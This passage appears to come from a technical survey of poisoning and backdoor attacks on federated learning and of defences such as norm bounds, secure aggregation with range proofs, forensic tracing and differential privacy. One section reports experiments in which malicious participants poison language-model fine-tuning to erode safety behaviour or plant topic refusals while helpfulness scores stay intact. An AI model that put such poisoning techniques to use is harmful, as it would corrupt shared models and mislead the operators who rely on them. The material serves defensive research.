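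In an idealised version of the test, several attacks succeeded almost completely on many datasets. Under more realistic conditions, the results depended heavily on the task. On Texas100, a dataset of tabular records, one attack stayed consistently effective while three others did poorly. On Purchase, one attack reached a high success rate at a particular percentage of attackers, but the model's ordinary accuracy collapsed at that same percentage, which an operator would probably notice. Several attacks still worked well on CIFAR-10 and on two text datasets. Raising the percentage of attackers didn't always strengthen the backdoor.

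One condition that makes the test harder for attackers is open to dispute. The researchers forbade attackers from enlarging their updates, on the grounds that this visibly harms the model. But model replacement, one of the six attacks, depends on enlarging updates, so its weak results are little evidence of how well the original version works. The test also used only 100 participants, far fewer than a deployment on phones, and the paper omits its results for untargeted attacks.

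Mouri and colleagues came closer to the scale of a phone deployment by testing XFED with 10,000 participants, 100 of them picked each round. On the Purchase dataset, the damage grew with the share of attackers until the model was nearly unusable. But that share ranged from 1% to 30%, and even 1% is 100 times the share of model poisoners that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic.

### Fake participants are cheaper than compromised ones

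Much of the disagreement about how many participants an attacker can realistically control comes from mixing two kinds of malicious participant. A compromised participant is a genuine device that an attacker has taken over, along with its data. A fake participant, like those in the MPAF attack, is one the attacker has created, with no real data. Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024), in *Fake or Compromised?*, point out that studies of compromised participants usually assume they make up less than 1% of the total, while studies of fake ones usually assume more than 10%. Both assumptions can be reasonable, but for different systems.

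They also tested a hybrid, in which the attacker compromises a few participants, trains an image generator on their data, and gives the generated images to many fake participants. Their cost estimates assume that control of an infected device costs $1 and that only one device in 100 has the target application. An attacker who needs 100 compromised participants must therefore buy control of 10,000 devices. The table shows results on CIFAR-10 with the median as the aggregation rule and attackers making up about 20% of participants. Random guessing would give 10% accuracy.

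| Attack | Compromised | Fake | Assumed cost | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake only | 0 | 251 | $251 | 32.8% |
| Hybrid | 1 | 249 | $250 | 13.3% |
| Hybrid | 5 | 244 | $500 | 11.5% |
| Compromised only | 200 | 0 | $20,000 | 10.6% |

A single compromised participant made the fakes almost as damaging as 200 compromised ones, even though its data included only one picture of an aeroplane and none of three other classes. Obtaining real data is therefore a much smaller obstacle than the difference in price suggests.

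The attacker's main obstacle is getting fake participants admitted. To make up a fifth of the participants in a federation with a million genuine phones, an attacker would need 250,000 fakes. Shejwalkar and colleagues and Mozaffari and colleagues assume that services such as Gboard and Siri can keep out fakes on that scale. Mozaffari and colleagues think that applications built on third-party software may be less well protected. An operator can therefore judge its risk better from how it checks new participants than from a general estimate of how many phones are infected.

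### Do deployed systems use only plain averaging?

Mozaffari and colleagues (2024) also state that plain averaging is the only rule applications use in practice, as Shejwalkar and colleagues did in 2021. For Gboard, this was already out of date by 2024. Xu and colleagues describe more than twenty Gboard language models trained with a norm bound and added noise to provide differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that the finished model reveals very little about any one user. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023) reports that all new training of language models for Gboard's production features required this guarantee.

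Such a server still averages the updates, but the cap greatly reduces what one phone can do. *Efficient Language Model Architectures for Differentially Private Federated Learning* (2024) lists settings of 3,000 rounds, 6,500 devices per round and a maximum update length of 5.0 for experiments on live keyboards. With these settings, one update can shift the average by at most 5/6,500, or about 0.0008. Xu and colleagues describe a British English run in which the noise on each parameter had a standard deviation seven times one device's maximum contribution. However, the noise doesn't stop updates that repeatedly push the model in the same direction.

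In the method Xu and colleagues describe, the phone's own code caps the update's length before sending it. That is enough for privacy, since an honest phone protects its own user. The serious weakness is that a compromised phone could skip this step. If the system also uses secure aggregation, the server can't check whether the cap was applied, because it can't see the length of an individual update.

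The newer Gboard system does all training on protected servers, so a compromised phone can no longer craft an update, though it can still send corrupted data.

Elsewhere, plain averaging is still common. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* lists 14 software platforms for federated learning. Eleven have no listed protection against poisoning, and the other three offer Krum or Bulyan. The list probably understates the available protection, because 12 of the 14 support differential privacy, which usually involves capping updates. It also doesn't show which features operators switch on.

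None of these studies documents a poisoning attack on a deployed federated system. Their evidence comes from simulations, cost estimates and descriptions of how systems work. The lack of a documented case is only mildly reassuring, because a small loss of accuracy from an attack could easily be mistaken for random variation in training.

### When one of five hospitals is dishonest

Random selection gives no protection when everyone takes part in every round. Suppose the server caps all updates at the same length and weights them equally. Over 100 rounds, one of five hospitals can push the average by up to 20 times the cap. A phone in the million-phone example takes part in about three of 3,000 rounds, so it can push the average by up to about 0.003 times the cap.

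Shejwalkar and colleagues consider model poisoning impractical in federated learning between organisations. An outside attacker would have to break into a bank or hospital with professionally maintained software and keep that access throughout training. A member organisation that cheated would breach its contract, and one that hacked another member could face criminal charges. The researchers therefore tested only data poisoning by the organisations' customers or patients, in a federation of 50 organisations. The poisoning had no effect even with plain averaging, whether the dishonest customers were spread evenly or concentrated in a few organisations.

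This argument is strong for outside attackers but weaker for members. A hospital that wants to skew the model already controls its own software, and with plain averaging it needs no accomplices, as the selfish and dictator participants showed. A contract deters it only if the others are likely to find out, and they see only the global model. The test with 50 organisations also provides little evidence about a group of five, where each member has ten times as much weight.

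### What practitioners worry about

Kuo and colleagues provide some evidence of how such groups deal with this. They interviewed 21 people between May and September 2025, for 30 to 60 minutes each. Ten worked for platform providers, seven were researchers and four came from organisations that hold data. About half worked on systems in production and the rest on prototypes. Most projects were in healthcare or finance.

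All of the interviewees said that their projects relied on established relationships and legal contracts. The contracts cover, for example, the training procedure, the data each member must supply, who may use the model, and penalties for violations. Kuo and colleagues note that a contract gives members a means of retaliating against an attack but no technical defence against one. Every deployment also had a single trusted coordinator, usually the leading member, which combined the updates and monitored training. One interviewee from a financial organisation doubted that this would last and expected groups to want technology that works without a trusted party.

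Interviewees worried less about sabotage than about privacy law, the cost of new systems, and whether every member would benefit fairly. Members with the least data often gain the most from a shared model, so groups tend to form among organisations of similar size. Some interviewees saw no need for advanced privacy technology in their projects, and others found encrypted computation too expensive for training.

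The study had only four interviewees from organisations that hold data, so it can't show how common these views are. Its findings also apply more to groups that have managed to form than to those that might form later. A group of trusted partners may have little reason to fear sabotage, but the same arrangements could work badly if it admitted competitors or strangers.

### Rewards for looking useful

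A participant may also distort the model without wanting to harm it. In *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) analyse settings where payments, rankings or access to the model depend on a measured score, which gives participants a reason to raise the score even if the model becomes less useful.

The manipulability index is the largest gain in score that one participant can obtain per unit of real usefulness lost. Suppose a hospital is paid according to accuracy on a public test set. If it tailors its updates to those test cases, the score might rise by 4 points while accuracy on real patients falls by 1, a ratio of 4. A second measure, the price of gaming, is the total usefulness lost when a given share of participants behave this way.

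The proposed remedies include keeping part of the test set private, auditing participants selectively and penalising those caught. Penalties must be large enough to make gaming unprofitable but small enough not to discourage honest cooperation or drive members away. Kim and colleagues' framework shows how incentives could go wrong, but they tested it in simulations and a federated experiment on Fashion-MNIST, which don't measure how often this happens in practice.

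The interviews suggest that this motive is still weak in practice. Kuo and colleagues found that most groups don't measure contributions, but expect them to be roughly equal and give everyone the final model. This removes the reward for faking a contribution, but a member can still gain by contributing little or by steering the model towards its own data.

### Fine-tuning language models

Recent experiments have moved from image classifiers to language models, where the damage may not show up in ordinary performance. In *Safe-FedLLM*, Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, two open models from 2024. Participants used LoRA, a common technique that trains small additional matrices instead of the full model, and shared those matrices. Honest participants trained on ordinary chat data, and malicious ones trained on examples of harmful answers.

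With Llama and one pair of datasets, making 20% of participants malicious lowered the model's safety score, as rated by an automated judge, from 75.8 to 20.8. Its general helpfulness score rose slightly, from 2.7 to 3.2, so an operator who checked only helpfulness would have seen no problem. When 30% of participants were malicious, the usual robust aggregation rules helped little.

| Method | Malicious participants | Safety score, text patterns | Safety score, automated judge |
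|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | none | 90.8 | 75.8 |
| Plain averaging | 30% | 51.7 | 14.8 |
| Trimmed mean | 30% | 51.5 | 11.4 |
| Multi-Krum | 30% | 60.2 | 20.6 |
| Divide-and-conquer | 30% | 60.0 | 16.9 |
| Best version of *Safe-FedLLM* | 30% | 91.9 | 77.1 |

The paper's own defence uses a simple classifier to recognise harmful updates from changes in the model's first layer, and the server gives suspicious participants less weight. The classifier needs labelled examples of honest and malicious updates before training starts, so it may do worse against attacks unlike those examples. The best version also requires each participant to train a second set of matrices just for this check. This may catch a participant who merely has harmful data, but one who controls their own software does not have to do the second training honestly.

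*Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) studies a narrower attack, in which malicious participants teach the model to refuse questions on a chosen topic. Because refusals are a normal part of safety training, this attack is harder to recognise than one that produces harmful answers. Refusals on the topic increased as the share of malicious participants rose from 1% to 20%. At 20%, general helpfulness and safety also began to fall.

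Most of these percentages would be implausible in a network of millions of phones, but not among a handful of companies that fine-tune a model together. In a group of five, one member with harmful data would make up 20% of the participants, the share at which Llama's safety score fell sharply.

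## Can updates stay hidden from the server and still be kept within limits?

A server can cap the length of updates it cannot read, because each participant can attach a cryptographic proof that its hidden update is within the limit. The cap stops one participant from replacing the model in a single round, but a frequent participant can still gradually plant a backdoor on rare inputs. Some systems check more than length, but they need far more computation or several servers that don't collude.

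### Adding up updates that the server cannot read

Secure aggregation hides each update behind random numbers, called masks, that cancel out in the sum. Bonawitz and colleagues published the standard protocol in 2017. *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) extends a later version with proofs about the hidden updates.

Suppose A, B and C again have the updates +0.6, −0.2 and +0.5, and the server weights them equally. The protocol needs whole numbers, so the participants count in tenths, which gives 6, −2 and 5. All sums wrap around at 1,000, so 1,009 becomes 9 and −107 becomes 893. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. Suppose A and B agree on 417, A and C on 250, and B and C on 862.

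| Participant | Update | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | + 417 + 250 | 673 |
| B | −2 | − 417 + 862 | 443 |
| C | 5 | − 250 − 862 | 893 |

The three numbers add up to 2,009, which wraps around to 9. Dividing by three gives 3 tenths, or 0.3, the correct average. Each number on its own looks random to the server. In practice, each pair of participants agrees on a short key and expands it into a separate mask for every parameter.

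If C loses its connection before sending anything, the masks no longer cancel. The numbers from A and B add up to 1,116, or 116 after wrapping. This total still includes the masks they share with C, which add up to 112. Subtracting 112 leaves 4, the sum of A's 6 and B's −2.

To make this correction possible, participants give each other backup pieces of their keys before sending their updates. They use Shamir secret sharing, which in its simplest form hides a key as the height at which a random line crosses the vertical axis. Each of the other participants gets a different point elsewhere on the line. A participant can't learn anything about the key from one point, because a line through it could cross the axis at any height, but two points determine the line. If A and B send the server their points for C's key, the server can recover the key and work out C's masks. Larger groups use a curve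 instead of a line, so that more participants have to cooperate to recover a key.

C may have been slow rather than offline. If its 893 arrives after the server has rebuilt its masks, the server can compute 893 + 250 + 862 = 2,005 and read C's update, 5. To prevent this, each participant adds a private mask, not shown in the table, which it shares with nobody but also backs up in pieces. The others help the server rebuild a participant's pairwise masks if that participant dropped out, or its private mask if its number arrived, but never both.

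This privacy prevents the server from using most of its defences. When it receives 673 from A, it can't tell whether the update was 6 or 600. It can't compute a median, measure how far apart two updates are, or reject an outlier. Cryptographic methods for general computation on hidden data could do these things, but Lycklama and colleagues consider their overhead prohibitive here. A participant can also corrupt the total by using masks that don't cancel, since the original protocol guarantees privacy but not a correct sum when participants cheat.

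### Tracing an attacker afterwards

Secure aggregation also prevents the server from finding out later who planted a backdoor. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, show how much a server can discover if it keeps the individual updates. Their method, FLForensics, starts when someone notices that the finished model gives a suspicious wrong answer. The server has saved the global model and the participants' updates at regular checkpoints, normally every ten rounds. It gives participant $i$ the score

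$$s_i = -\sum_{t} \eta_t \, \nabla \ell(x, y; G_t) \cdot \Delta_{i,t}$$

Here $x$ is the misclassified input, $y$ is the wrong label, and $\ell$ is the model's error when $y$ is treated as the correct label. The gradient $\nabla \ell$ points in the direction that increases this error fastest. $\eta_t$ is the server's learning rate, and the sum covers the checkpoints at which the participant took part. A high score means the participant's updates pushed the model towards the wrong answer. With a single parameter, a gradient of −2, an update of +0.3 and a learning rate of 1, one checkpoint adds 0.6 to the score.

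An honest participant can also get a high score. If the wrong label is "bird", a participant with many pictures of birds also pushes the model towards that answer. The server therefore calculates a second score with the same label and a random input. The honest participant scores high on both inputs, while an attacker scores high only on the first. The server groups participants by their two scores and flags the groups whose second score is low relative to the first.

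The researchers tested FLForensics against three attacks on five datasets, with a fifth of the participants malicious. It classified 95% to 100% of participants correctly in all 15 tests. FLDetector, a method that looks for inconsistent updates during training, got 0% to 96% right. The saved models and updates took up 3 to 22 gigabytes, which is little for a data centre. In one of FLForensics' weaker cases, a backdoor on CIFAR-10, retraining without the flagged participants reduced the backdoor's success rate from 17.4% to 5.6%.

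Attackers can make themselves harder to trace by attacking less often, but this also weakens the backdoor. When each attacker attacked in a random fifth of the rounds, FLForensics missed 35% of the attackers, and the backdoor's success rate fell from 68% to 20%. Tracing also can't begin until someone notices a wrong answer. A phone that takes part only once would leave no trace unless the server happened to save that round.

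With secure aggregation, the server could still calculate this score for the sum of the updates. That would show in which rounds the group as a whole pushed towards the wrong answer, but not which member was responsible.

### How much a cap on length guarantees

A norm bound can limit the damage in advance, without identifying anyone. Take the rule in which the server adds up the updates and multiplies the total by $\eta/n$, its learning rate divided by the size of the federation. Let $G_{t+1}^{0}$ be the model that would result if participant $k$ sent zero and the others sent the same updates as before. Subtracting one result from the other leaves only participant $k$'s term. If its update can be no longer than $B$, then

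$$\lVert G_{t+1} - G_{t+1}^{0} \rVert = \frac{\eta}{n} \lVert \Delta_k \rVert \le \frac{\eta B}{n}$$

If the server sets $\eta$ so that it takes a plain average of the $m$ updates in the round, the limit is $B/m$. With a weighted average, the limit is the participant's weight times $B$.

Suppose ten hospitals have equal weights and the cap is 2. Each hospital can shift the model by at most 0.2 per round. If a backdoor requires a shift of 3, a dishonest hospital needs at least 15 rounds, and more if the others' training partly reverses the shift. Without a cap, it could send one update of length 30 and finish in one round. Attackers who work together need fewer rounds, because $c$ attackers pushing in the same direction for $T$ rounds can shift the model by up to $cT\eta B/n$.

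The effect also depends on how the server measures length. The usual measure is the $L_2$ norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. In a model with a million parameters, an $L_2$ cap of 5 allows a participant to change one parameter by 5 or every parameter by 0.005. An $L_\infty$ bound instead caps the change to each parameter separately. A limit of 0.005 per parameter allows the second update but not the first.

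Honest updates shrink as the model improves, so a cap that fits the early rounds lets attackers send overly large updates later. Lycklama and colleagues set the cap each round at 1.5 times the median of the update lengths that participants report. The server doesn't have to verify these reports, since a minority of false reports can't move the median very far. In their digit-recognition task, this produced caps between 0.24 and 0.86.

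### Backdoors that fit under the cap

The same researchers tested norm bounds against backdoors in handwritten digit recognition, with 30 of 3,383 participants in each round, and in CIFAR-10 image classification, with 40 of 100. The attacker controlled one participant in each round it attacked.

Some of the backdoors affected common inputs, such as ordinary 7s that the attacker wanted the model to read as 1s. Others affected rare inputs, such as European-style 7s, or Southwest Airlines planes that the attacker wanted the model to label as trucks.

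| Attacker takes part in | Cap | Backdoor on common inputs | Backdoor on rare inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| one round | no | succeeds, then fades within a few rounds | succeeds and, for digits, lasts at least 200 rounds |
| one round | yes | fails | fails |
| every round | yes | works on fewer than 10% of the target inputs | works on half of them after 75 rounds (digits) or 500 rounds (CIFAR-10) |

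The cap therefore stops model replacement, even when the attacker knows the cap and adapts to it. It fails against an attacker who makes small changes over many rounds and targets inputs that few other participants have. Honest participants with ordinary 7s correct the model in every round, but few of them have European 7s, so changes that affect those are rarely corrected and accumulate. The attacker also has little need to craft its updates, because training normally on mislabelled examples was at least half as successful as the best crafted updates.

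An attacker can also turn common inputs into rare ones by adding an artificial pattern of pixels. When Lycklama and colleagues did this to ordinary pictures, the backdoor's success rate rose by more than 85 percentage points for digits and 25 for CIFAR-10.

A tighter cap doesn't really solve the problem. If it stopped one hospital from gradually teaching the model about strange inputs, it would also stop an honest hospital from teaching it about a rare disease, because the model learns both in the same way.

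More attackers per round also weaken the protection for common inputs. In the digit task, the backdoor almost never worked with up to two attackers among the 30 participants, but it worked more than half the time with eight.

Lycklama and colleagues still consider norm bounds worthwhile, because an attacker would need to compromise more than 1% of a large phone network to take part continuously. In a group of hospitals that all join every round, a single dishonest member already takes part continuously.

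### Proving that a hidden update is short enough

Because a compromised phone could skip capping its own update, the server needs proof from every participant that its hidden update is within the cap. RoFL, the system that Lycklama and colleagues built, combines masks with commitments, which fix a number without revealing it. To commit to a number $w$, a participant picks a random number $r$ and computes

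$$C = g^{w} h^{r}$$

where $g$ and $h$ are public. The calculation takes place in a group, a set of values in which multiplication wraps around much as addition did above.

A small example uses $g = 2$ and $h = 3$ and keeps only the remainder after dividing by 23. A participant commits to 2 with the random number 4 by computing $2^2 \times 3^4 = 324$, which leaves a remainder of 2. Another commits to 3 with the random number 5 by computing $2^3 \times 3^5 = 1{,}944$, which leaves 12. Multiplying the two commitments gives 24, which leaves 1. Committing to the sum of the two numbers, 5, with the sum of the two random numbers, 9, also leaves 1. Anyone can therefore multiply commitments to separate numbers to get a commitment to their total.

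The commitment hides the number because, for every other $w$, some $r$ would give the same result. A participant could change its number afterwards only if it knew which power of $g$ equals $h$. That power is easy to find in this tiny group, since $2^8 = 256$ leaves a remainder of 3, but no known method can find it in a feasible time in the groups that real systems use.

A range proof then shows that the committed number is small. Suppose the limit is 7, the largest number that three binary digits can represent. A participant whose number is 5, or 101 in binary, commits separately to 1, 0 and 1. It proves that each commitment contains either 0 or 1, without showing which. The server combines the three commitments with the weights 4, 2 and 1 and checks that the result matches the commitment to the original number. A participant with the number 12 can't pass, because three binary digits can't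 represent 12. To allow negative numbers, a system can add a fixed amount to every number first.

Proving each digit separately would take far too much data for a whole model. RoFL uses Bulletproofs, a method that compresses the range proofs for all parameters into one. For $\ell$ parameters of $b$ bits each, the proof contains

$$2(\log_2 b + \log_2 \ell) + 4$$

group elements. With 262,144 parameters of 8 bits, that is 46 elements, or about 1.5 kilobytes.

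This is enough for a cap on each parameter. For a cap on the length of the whole update, the participant also commits to the square of every parameter, proves that the squares are correct, and proves that their sum is below $B^2$. The participant still has to prove that each parameter is small, because the arithmetic wraps around. If numbers wrapped at 101, the square of 45, which is 2,025, would become 5, so an update of 45 would pass a limit of 25 on the squared length.

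The random number $r$ in RoFL's commitments is also the participant's mask. When the server multiplies all the commitments, it gets a commitment to the sum of the updates, which it can open once it has the sum of the masks. Each participant also sends $g^r$, which lets the server check that the masks add up correctly. If a range proof fails, the server discards the update and flags the sender. If the masks are inconsistent, the server abandons the round and starts again with other participants.

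### The cost of the proofs

The proofs are practical for small models but would be burdensome for large ones. For 262,000 parameters, a fast machine took about two and a half minutes to produce them and a weak one took eight to nine minutes. The server needed about 20 seconds to check each participant's update. Each participant uploaded 51 megabytes for a cap on every parameter or 75 megabytes for a cap on the update's length, compared with about 1 megabyte for the bare update. Almost all of the upload size comes from the separate commitments for every parameter, not from the range proof.

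When the cap applies to each parameter separately, the server can save time by checking a random sample of parameters. It chooses the sample after the participants have sent their commitments, so they can't adjust their numbers to suit it. If 0.5% of the parameters in an update exceed the cap, the chance of missing them all in a sample of $k$ is roughly $0.995^k$. This falls below one in 100 million when the sample has about 3,700 parameters, however large the model is. With sampling, the fast machine's proving time fell from 154 seconds to 9.

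Sampling protects much less against an attacker that exceeds the cap in only a few parameters. One oversized parameter among 262,000 has about a 1.4% chance of being in such a sample. Lycklama and colleagues argue that an attack this narrow would have to be extremely sophisticated.

Sampling doesn't work for caps on an update's length, because a single hidden overflow can make the sum of squares wrong. RoFL can instead train a compressed version of the update with fewer numbers. The table gives results for a CIFAR-10 model with 273,000 parameters and 48 participants.

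| Method | Time per round | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Secure aggregation without a cap | 21 seconds | 86% |
| Cap on length | 2,250 seconds (estimate) | 85% |
| Cap on length, compressed update | 208 seconds | 82% |
| Cap on each parameter | 2,216 seconds (estimate) | 85% |
| Cap on each parameter, random sample | 131 seconds | 85% |

The relative slowdown depends on how long training itself takes. For a text model with 818,000 parameters, a round took 881 seconds without a cap and 1,114 seconds with sampled checks.

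ACORN, a 2023 system by Bell and colleagues, reduces the amount of data participants have to send. According to Rizzini and colleagues, for the same kind of CIFAR-10 model, it takes about 76 seconds per participant to produce the proofs and 0.3 seconds to check them, and it adds 2 kilobytes to the upload. The times are only roughly comparable with RoFL's because the machines differ, but that doesn't explain the gap between ACORN's kilobytes and RoFL's tens of megabytes.

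### Finishing the sum when participants cheat

A cap is less useful if one participant can stop the server from finishing the sum. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and colleagues, 2025) reports that RoFL and the basic version of ACORN can detect a participant that breaks the protocol but then have to abandon the sum. The other systems it compares can remove that participant and continue.

| System | Message exchanges per sum | Continues despite cheating | What it can check |
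|---|---|---|---|
| EIFFeL | 4 | yes | any rule for a single update |
| RoFL | 6 | no | norm bounds |
| ACORN, basic version | 7 | no | norm bounds |
| ACORN, robust version | 9 to 13 for 1,000 participants | yes | norm bounds |
| Armadillo | 3 | yes | norm bounds |

EIFFeL (Chowdhury et al., 2022) is the most flexible because participants secret-share their updates and check one another's. But each participant's work grows with the square of the number of participants, and the server's work grows with the cube. Going from 10 participants to 100 therefore means roughly 100 times as much work for each participant and 1,000 times as much for the server.

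Armadillo saves work by reducing the sum of long updates to a sum of short keys. Each participant encrypts its update as

$$y_i = A s_i + e_i + c\,\Delta_i$$

where $A$ is a public matrix, $s_i$ is a secret key of several hundred to a thousand numbers, $e_i$ is a little random noise, and $c$ is a constant large enough to keep the update distinguishable from the noise. Adding up the encrypted updates gives

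$$\sum_i y_i = A\sum_i s_i + \sum_i e_i + c\sum_i \Delta_i$$

The server needs only the sum of the keys to decrypt the total. Each participant splits its key among a small committee drawn from the whole federation. Each committee member adds up the pieces it received, and the server combines these results into the sum of the keys. If a participant drops out before sending its encrypted update, the server can simply leave that participant out, because there are no pairwise masks to repair.

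Every participant proves that it encrypted its update correctly, that it split its key properly and that its update is within the cap. A dishonest participant could still send a false piece of its key to one committee member, so that the members would add up different sets of keys. The member that receives the false piece can complain, but it has to attach a proof that the piece was false, because dishonest members could otherwise get honest participants excluded. Once the server confirms a complaint, all members leave out the participant that sent the false piece.

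With Armadillo, a cheating participant can affect the sum only by choosing a harmful update within the cap. Ma and colleagues report that Armadillo needs about 1.6 times as much computation per participant as the robust version of ACORN, but finishes up to 8.9 times faster because it exchanges fewer messages.

These guarantees assume that the server follows the protocol, even if it tries to learn what it can. Ma and colleagues add that some earlier systems claim privacy against a server that breaks the protocol, but that nobody has proved this for the versions that check updates. The experiments also allow for at most 5% dishonest participants, so they don't cover a group of five hospitals with one dishonest member, which is 20%.

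### Testing hidden updates on other participants' data

A more informative test is whether an update improves the model. *SLVR* (Choi, Rachuri and colleagues, 2025) runs this test on data from other participants without revealing the data or the update. Each participant splits its update and a small sample of its data into random shares, one for each of several computing nodes, which could be separate servers or a committee of participants. No single node can learn anything from its share, but together the nodes can calculate with the hidden values.

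The nodes process each update in four steps:

1. They compare its length with a multiple of the median length.
2. They pick $2f + 1$ participants at random, where $f$ is the assumed number of attackers, so that most of the test data come from honest participants.
3. They measure how much the update raises or lowers the model's accuracy on each of these participants' samples, and take a trimmed mean of the results.
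4. They rank all updates by this score, drop as many of the lowest as there are assumed attackers, and add up the rest.

The nodes never learn the scores or which updates they dropped. The next table gives the model's accuracy after 500 rounds when 10 of 100 participants were attackers who adapted to the defence. SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers.

| Dataset | Norm bound only | SLVR |
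|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 88.3% | 97.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 70.9% | 83.0% |
| SVHN | 19.8% | 83.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 21.8% | 73.3% |

The norm bound did much worse here than in the tests by Shejwalkar and colleagues, probably because attackers made up at most 1% of the participants in those tests. Against simpler attacks, such as random noise or swapped labels, SLVR was no better than a norm bound.

Testing accuracy is also fairer to participants whose data changes. In another experiment, some participants switched from MNIST to SVHN during training, and their updates became much longer. The norm bounds rejected these honest updates, so the model learned little about the new data. With its own length check turned off, SLVR accepted them because some of the participants who supplied its test data had also switched.

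SLVR is too slow for large federations. With ResNet-18 and 20 participants over a simulated internet connection, the accuracy test took 58 minutes and the length check another 14, even though each test sample contained only ten examples. These timings assume that the nodes follow the protocol. Much of the work could run in parallel on better hardware.

The experiments cover only attacks that lower overall accuracy. A backdoor on rare inputs would probably pass, since it would hardly affect the model's accuracy on other participants' ordinary data.

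### Splitting the work between two servers

*AlphaFL*, by Jiang, Zarezadeh and colleagues, uses two servers to make norm checks more efficient. A participant with an update of 6 might send 417 to one server and −411 to the other. Each number looks random on its own, but the servers can each add up the numbers they receive from all participants, then combine their two totals at the end to get the sum of the updates.

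The participant also sends both servers shares of a tag, which is the update multiplied by a secret key, so that neither server can alter its share undetected. If the key is 7, the tag for an update of 6 is 42. If a server secretly raised its share by 1, the update would become 7 and the tag would have to be 49. The server can't correct the tag because it knows only part of the key, so the final check fails and the servers stop.

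The servers calculate a cap from the participants' hidden updates and multiply each update by a hidden 1 if it is within the cap or a hidden 0 if it isn't. Neither server learns the cap or which updates exceeded it. Attackers therefore can't learn the cap from a corrupted server, but an honest participant also can't find out whether its update counted.

AlphaFL takes 25% to 79% more time than Elsa, an earlier two-server system with weaker protection against dishonest servers. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that norm checks don't stop backdoors on rare inputs.

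The main obstacle is finding two organisations that participants trust not to collude. Lycklama and colleagues report that companies they spoke to had struggled to set up such an arrangement, even with an outside non-profit running one of the servers. A group of hospitals may find it easier, because two members could each run a server.

### Differential privacy as a limit on influence

Differential privacy limits what one participant can change in the finished model by combining a norm bound with random noise. Consider two training runs that are identical except that one participant is missing from the second. For any set $S$ of possible models, the guarantee is

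$$\Pr[\text{model} \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[\text{model without the participant} \in S] + \delta$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ means a stricter limit, and $\delta$ is a very small allowance for failure. Let $S$ contain all models with a particular backdoor. If such a model would arise by chance in 0.1% of runs and $\varepsilon$ is 1, one attacker can raise the probability to at most about 0.27%, plus $\delta$. If the guarantee covers all of training, this limit holds however patient the attacker is and however rare the inputs that trigger the backdoor are, which a norm bound alone can't ensure.

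The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of attackers grows. If $\delta$ is zero, the factor for $k$ attackers is $e^{k\varepsilon}$. With ten attackers and $\varepsilon = 1$, or one attacker and $\varepsilon = 10$, the factor is about 22,000, which is too large for the guarantee to rule out much.

This noise makes the model less accurate because, unlike the masks, it has to remain in the sum. Suppose the server adds noise to each parameter of the summed updates with a standard deviation equal to the cap of 5, then divides by the number of participants. With a million parameters and 6,500 participants, the noise in the average has a total length of about 0.77. The average update can be up to 5 long, so much of what the model should learn survives. With ten hospitals, the noise has a length of about 500, which is 100 times the longest possible average update. Differential privacy therefore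 works far better for large phone networks than for small groups, where one member has the most influence.

Lycklama and colleagues expect noise to help against rare-input backdoors because it makes unusual examples harder to memorise. The same effect makes genuine rare cases harder to learn from.

The limit also holds only if the attacker obeys the cap and someone adds the right amount of noise. If participants add the noise themselves, a dishonest one could disguise a harmful change as noise. Rizzini and colleagues describe systems in which participants prove they drew their noise from a verifiable random source.

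### Proofs that a participant trained honestly

The strictest check requires a participant to prove that it computed its update by running the declared training method on data it committed to beforehand. The participant translates training into a long list of additions and multiplications, then proves that it carried out every one correctly. This would prevent it from enlarging its update, subtracting other participants' contributions or sending a vector unrelated to its data.

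Rizzini and colleagues reviewed 13 systems for verifying federated learning and concluded that their proofs rarely scale to modern models. One system could handle only a naive Bayes classifier, a simple statistical model. Another had to split the work into 90,000 separate proofs to train a small neural network for 1,200 iterations on 75 examples of iris flowers.

Outside federated learning, the best proof systems can handle around ten million parameters, and checking a proof takes less than a second. But producing one takes 6 to 22 minutes per training step for medium-sized image models. A participant that takes 100 steps in a round would need 10 to 37 hours to prove them all.

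Proofs about neural networks take a lot of computation, partly because the networks contain operations, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, that don't reduce neatly to addition and multiplication. Training only a small set of added parameters, as LoRA does, is a promising way to reduce that computation.

Some systems save time by proving less. One proves only that the participant's model reaches a certain accuracy. In another, the server repeats a random part of the participant's training inside protected hardware and compares the results. This takes less computation but gives that hardware access to the participant's data.

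Even a complete proof of training doesn't stop data poisoning. If a participant labels its European 7s as 1s, commits to those examples and trains exactly as the protocol requires, the proof is valid, but the update still trains the model to read those 7s as 1s. A commitment prevents the participant from swapping its data later, but doesn't show that the labels were correct. This gap seems serious, because in the tests of norm bounds, ordinary training on mislabelled rare inputs was enough to plant a lasting backdoor.

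A proof also does not show that two participants are different people, so an attacker with 100 fake participants could produce 100 valid proofs. Rizzini and colleagues found that none of the 13 systems fully solves this problem, so an operator still has to check who joins.

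## How can participants check that the server added up the updates correctly?

Participants can check the server's sum without seeing one another's updates if each attaches a cryptographic value that adds up in the same way as the update. With the fastest methods, checking the total for a million parameters takes about a hundredth of a second. Checking that the server left nobody out is much harder, because an update the server discarded looks the same as one that never arrived.

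### What a dishonest server can do

Suppose again that A, B and C send +0.6, −0.2 and +0.5, and that the server has promised a plain average.

| What the server does | Combined change |
|---|---|
| Averages the three updates | 0.30 |
| Leaves out B | 0.55 |
| Counts C twice | 0.35 |
| Replaces B's −0.2 with +0.4 | 0.50 |
| Adds a fake participant that sends −0.9 | 0.00 |

A would not find any of these results suspicious. *zkFL* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) adds that a server can favour participants it knows to be compromised or simulate many fake ones. *Verifiability and Privacy in Federated Learning through Context-Hiding Multi-Key Homomorphic Authenticators* (Bottoni, Zizzo and colleagues, 2025) mentions servers that ignore whole groups of users or plant backdoors. A server can plant a backdoor without model replacement by sending out a model that contains one.

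Fake participants threaten privacy as well as accuracy. If the server controls B and C, it can subtract their updates from the total and recover A's, even with secure aggregation.

### Sending different models to different participants

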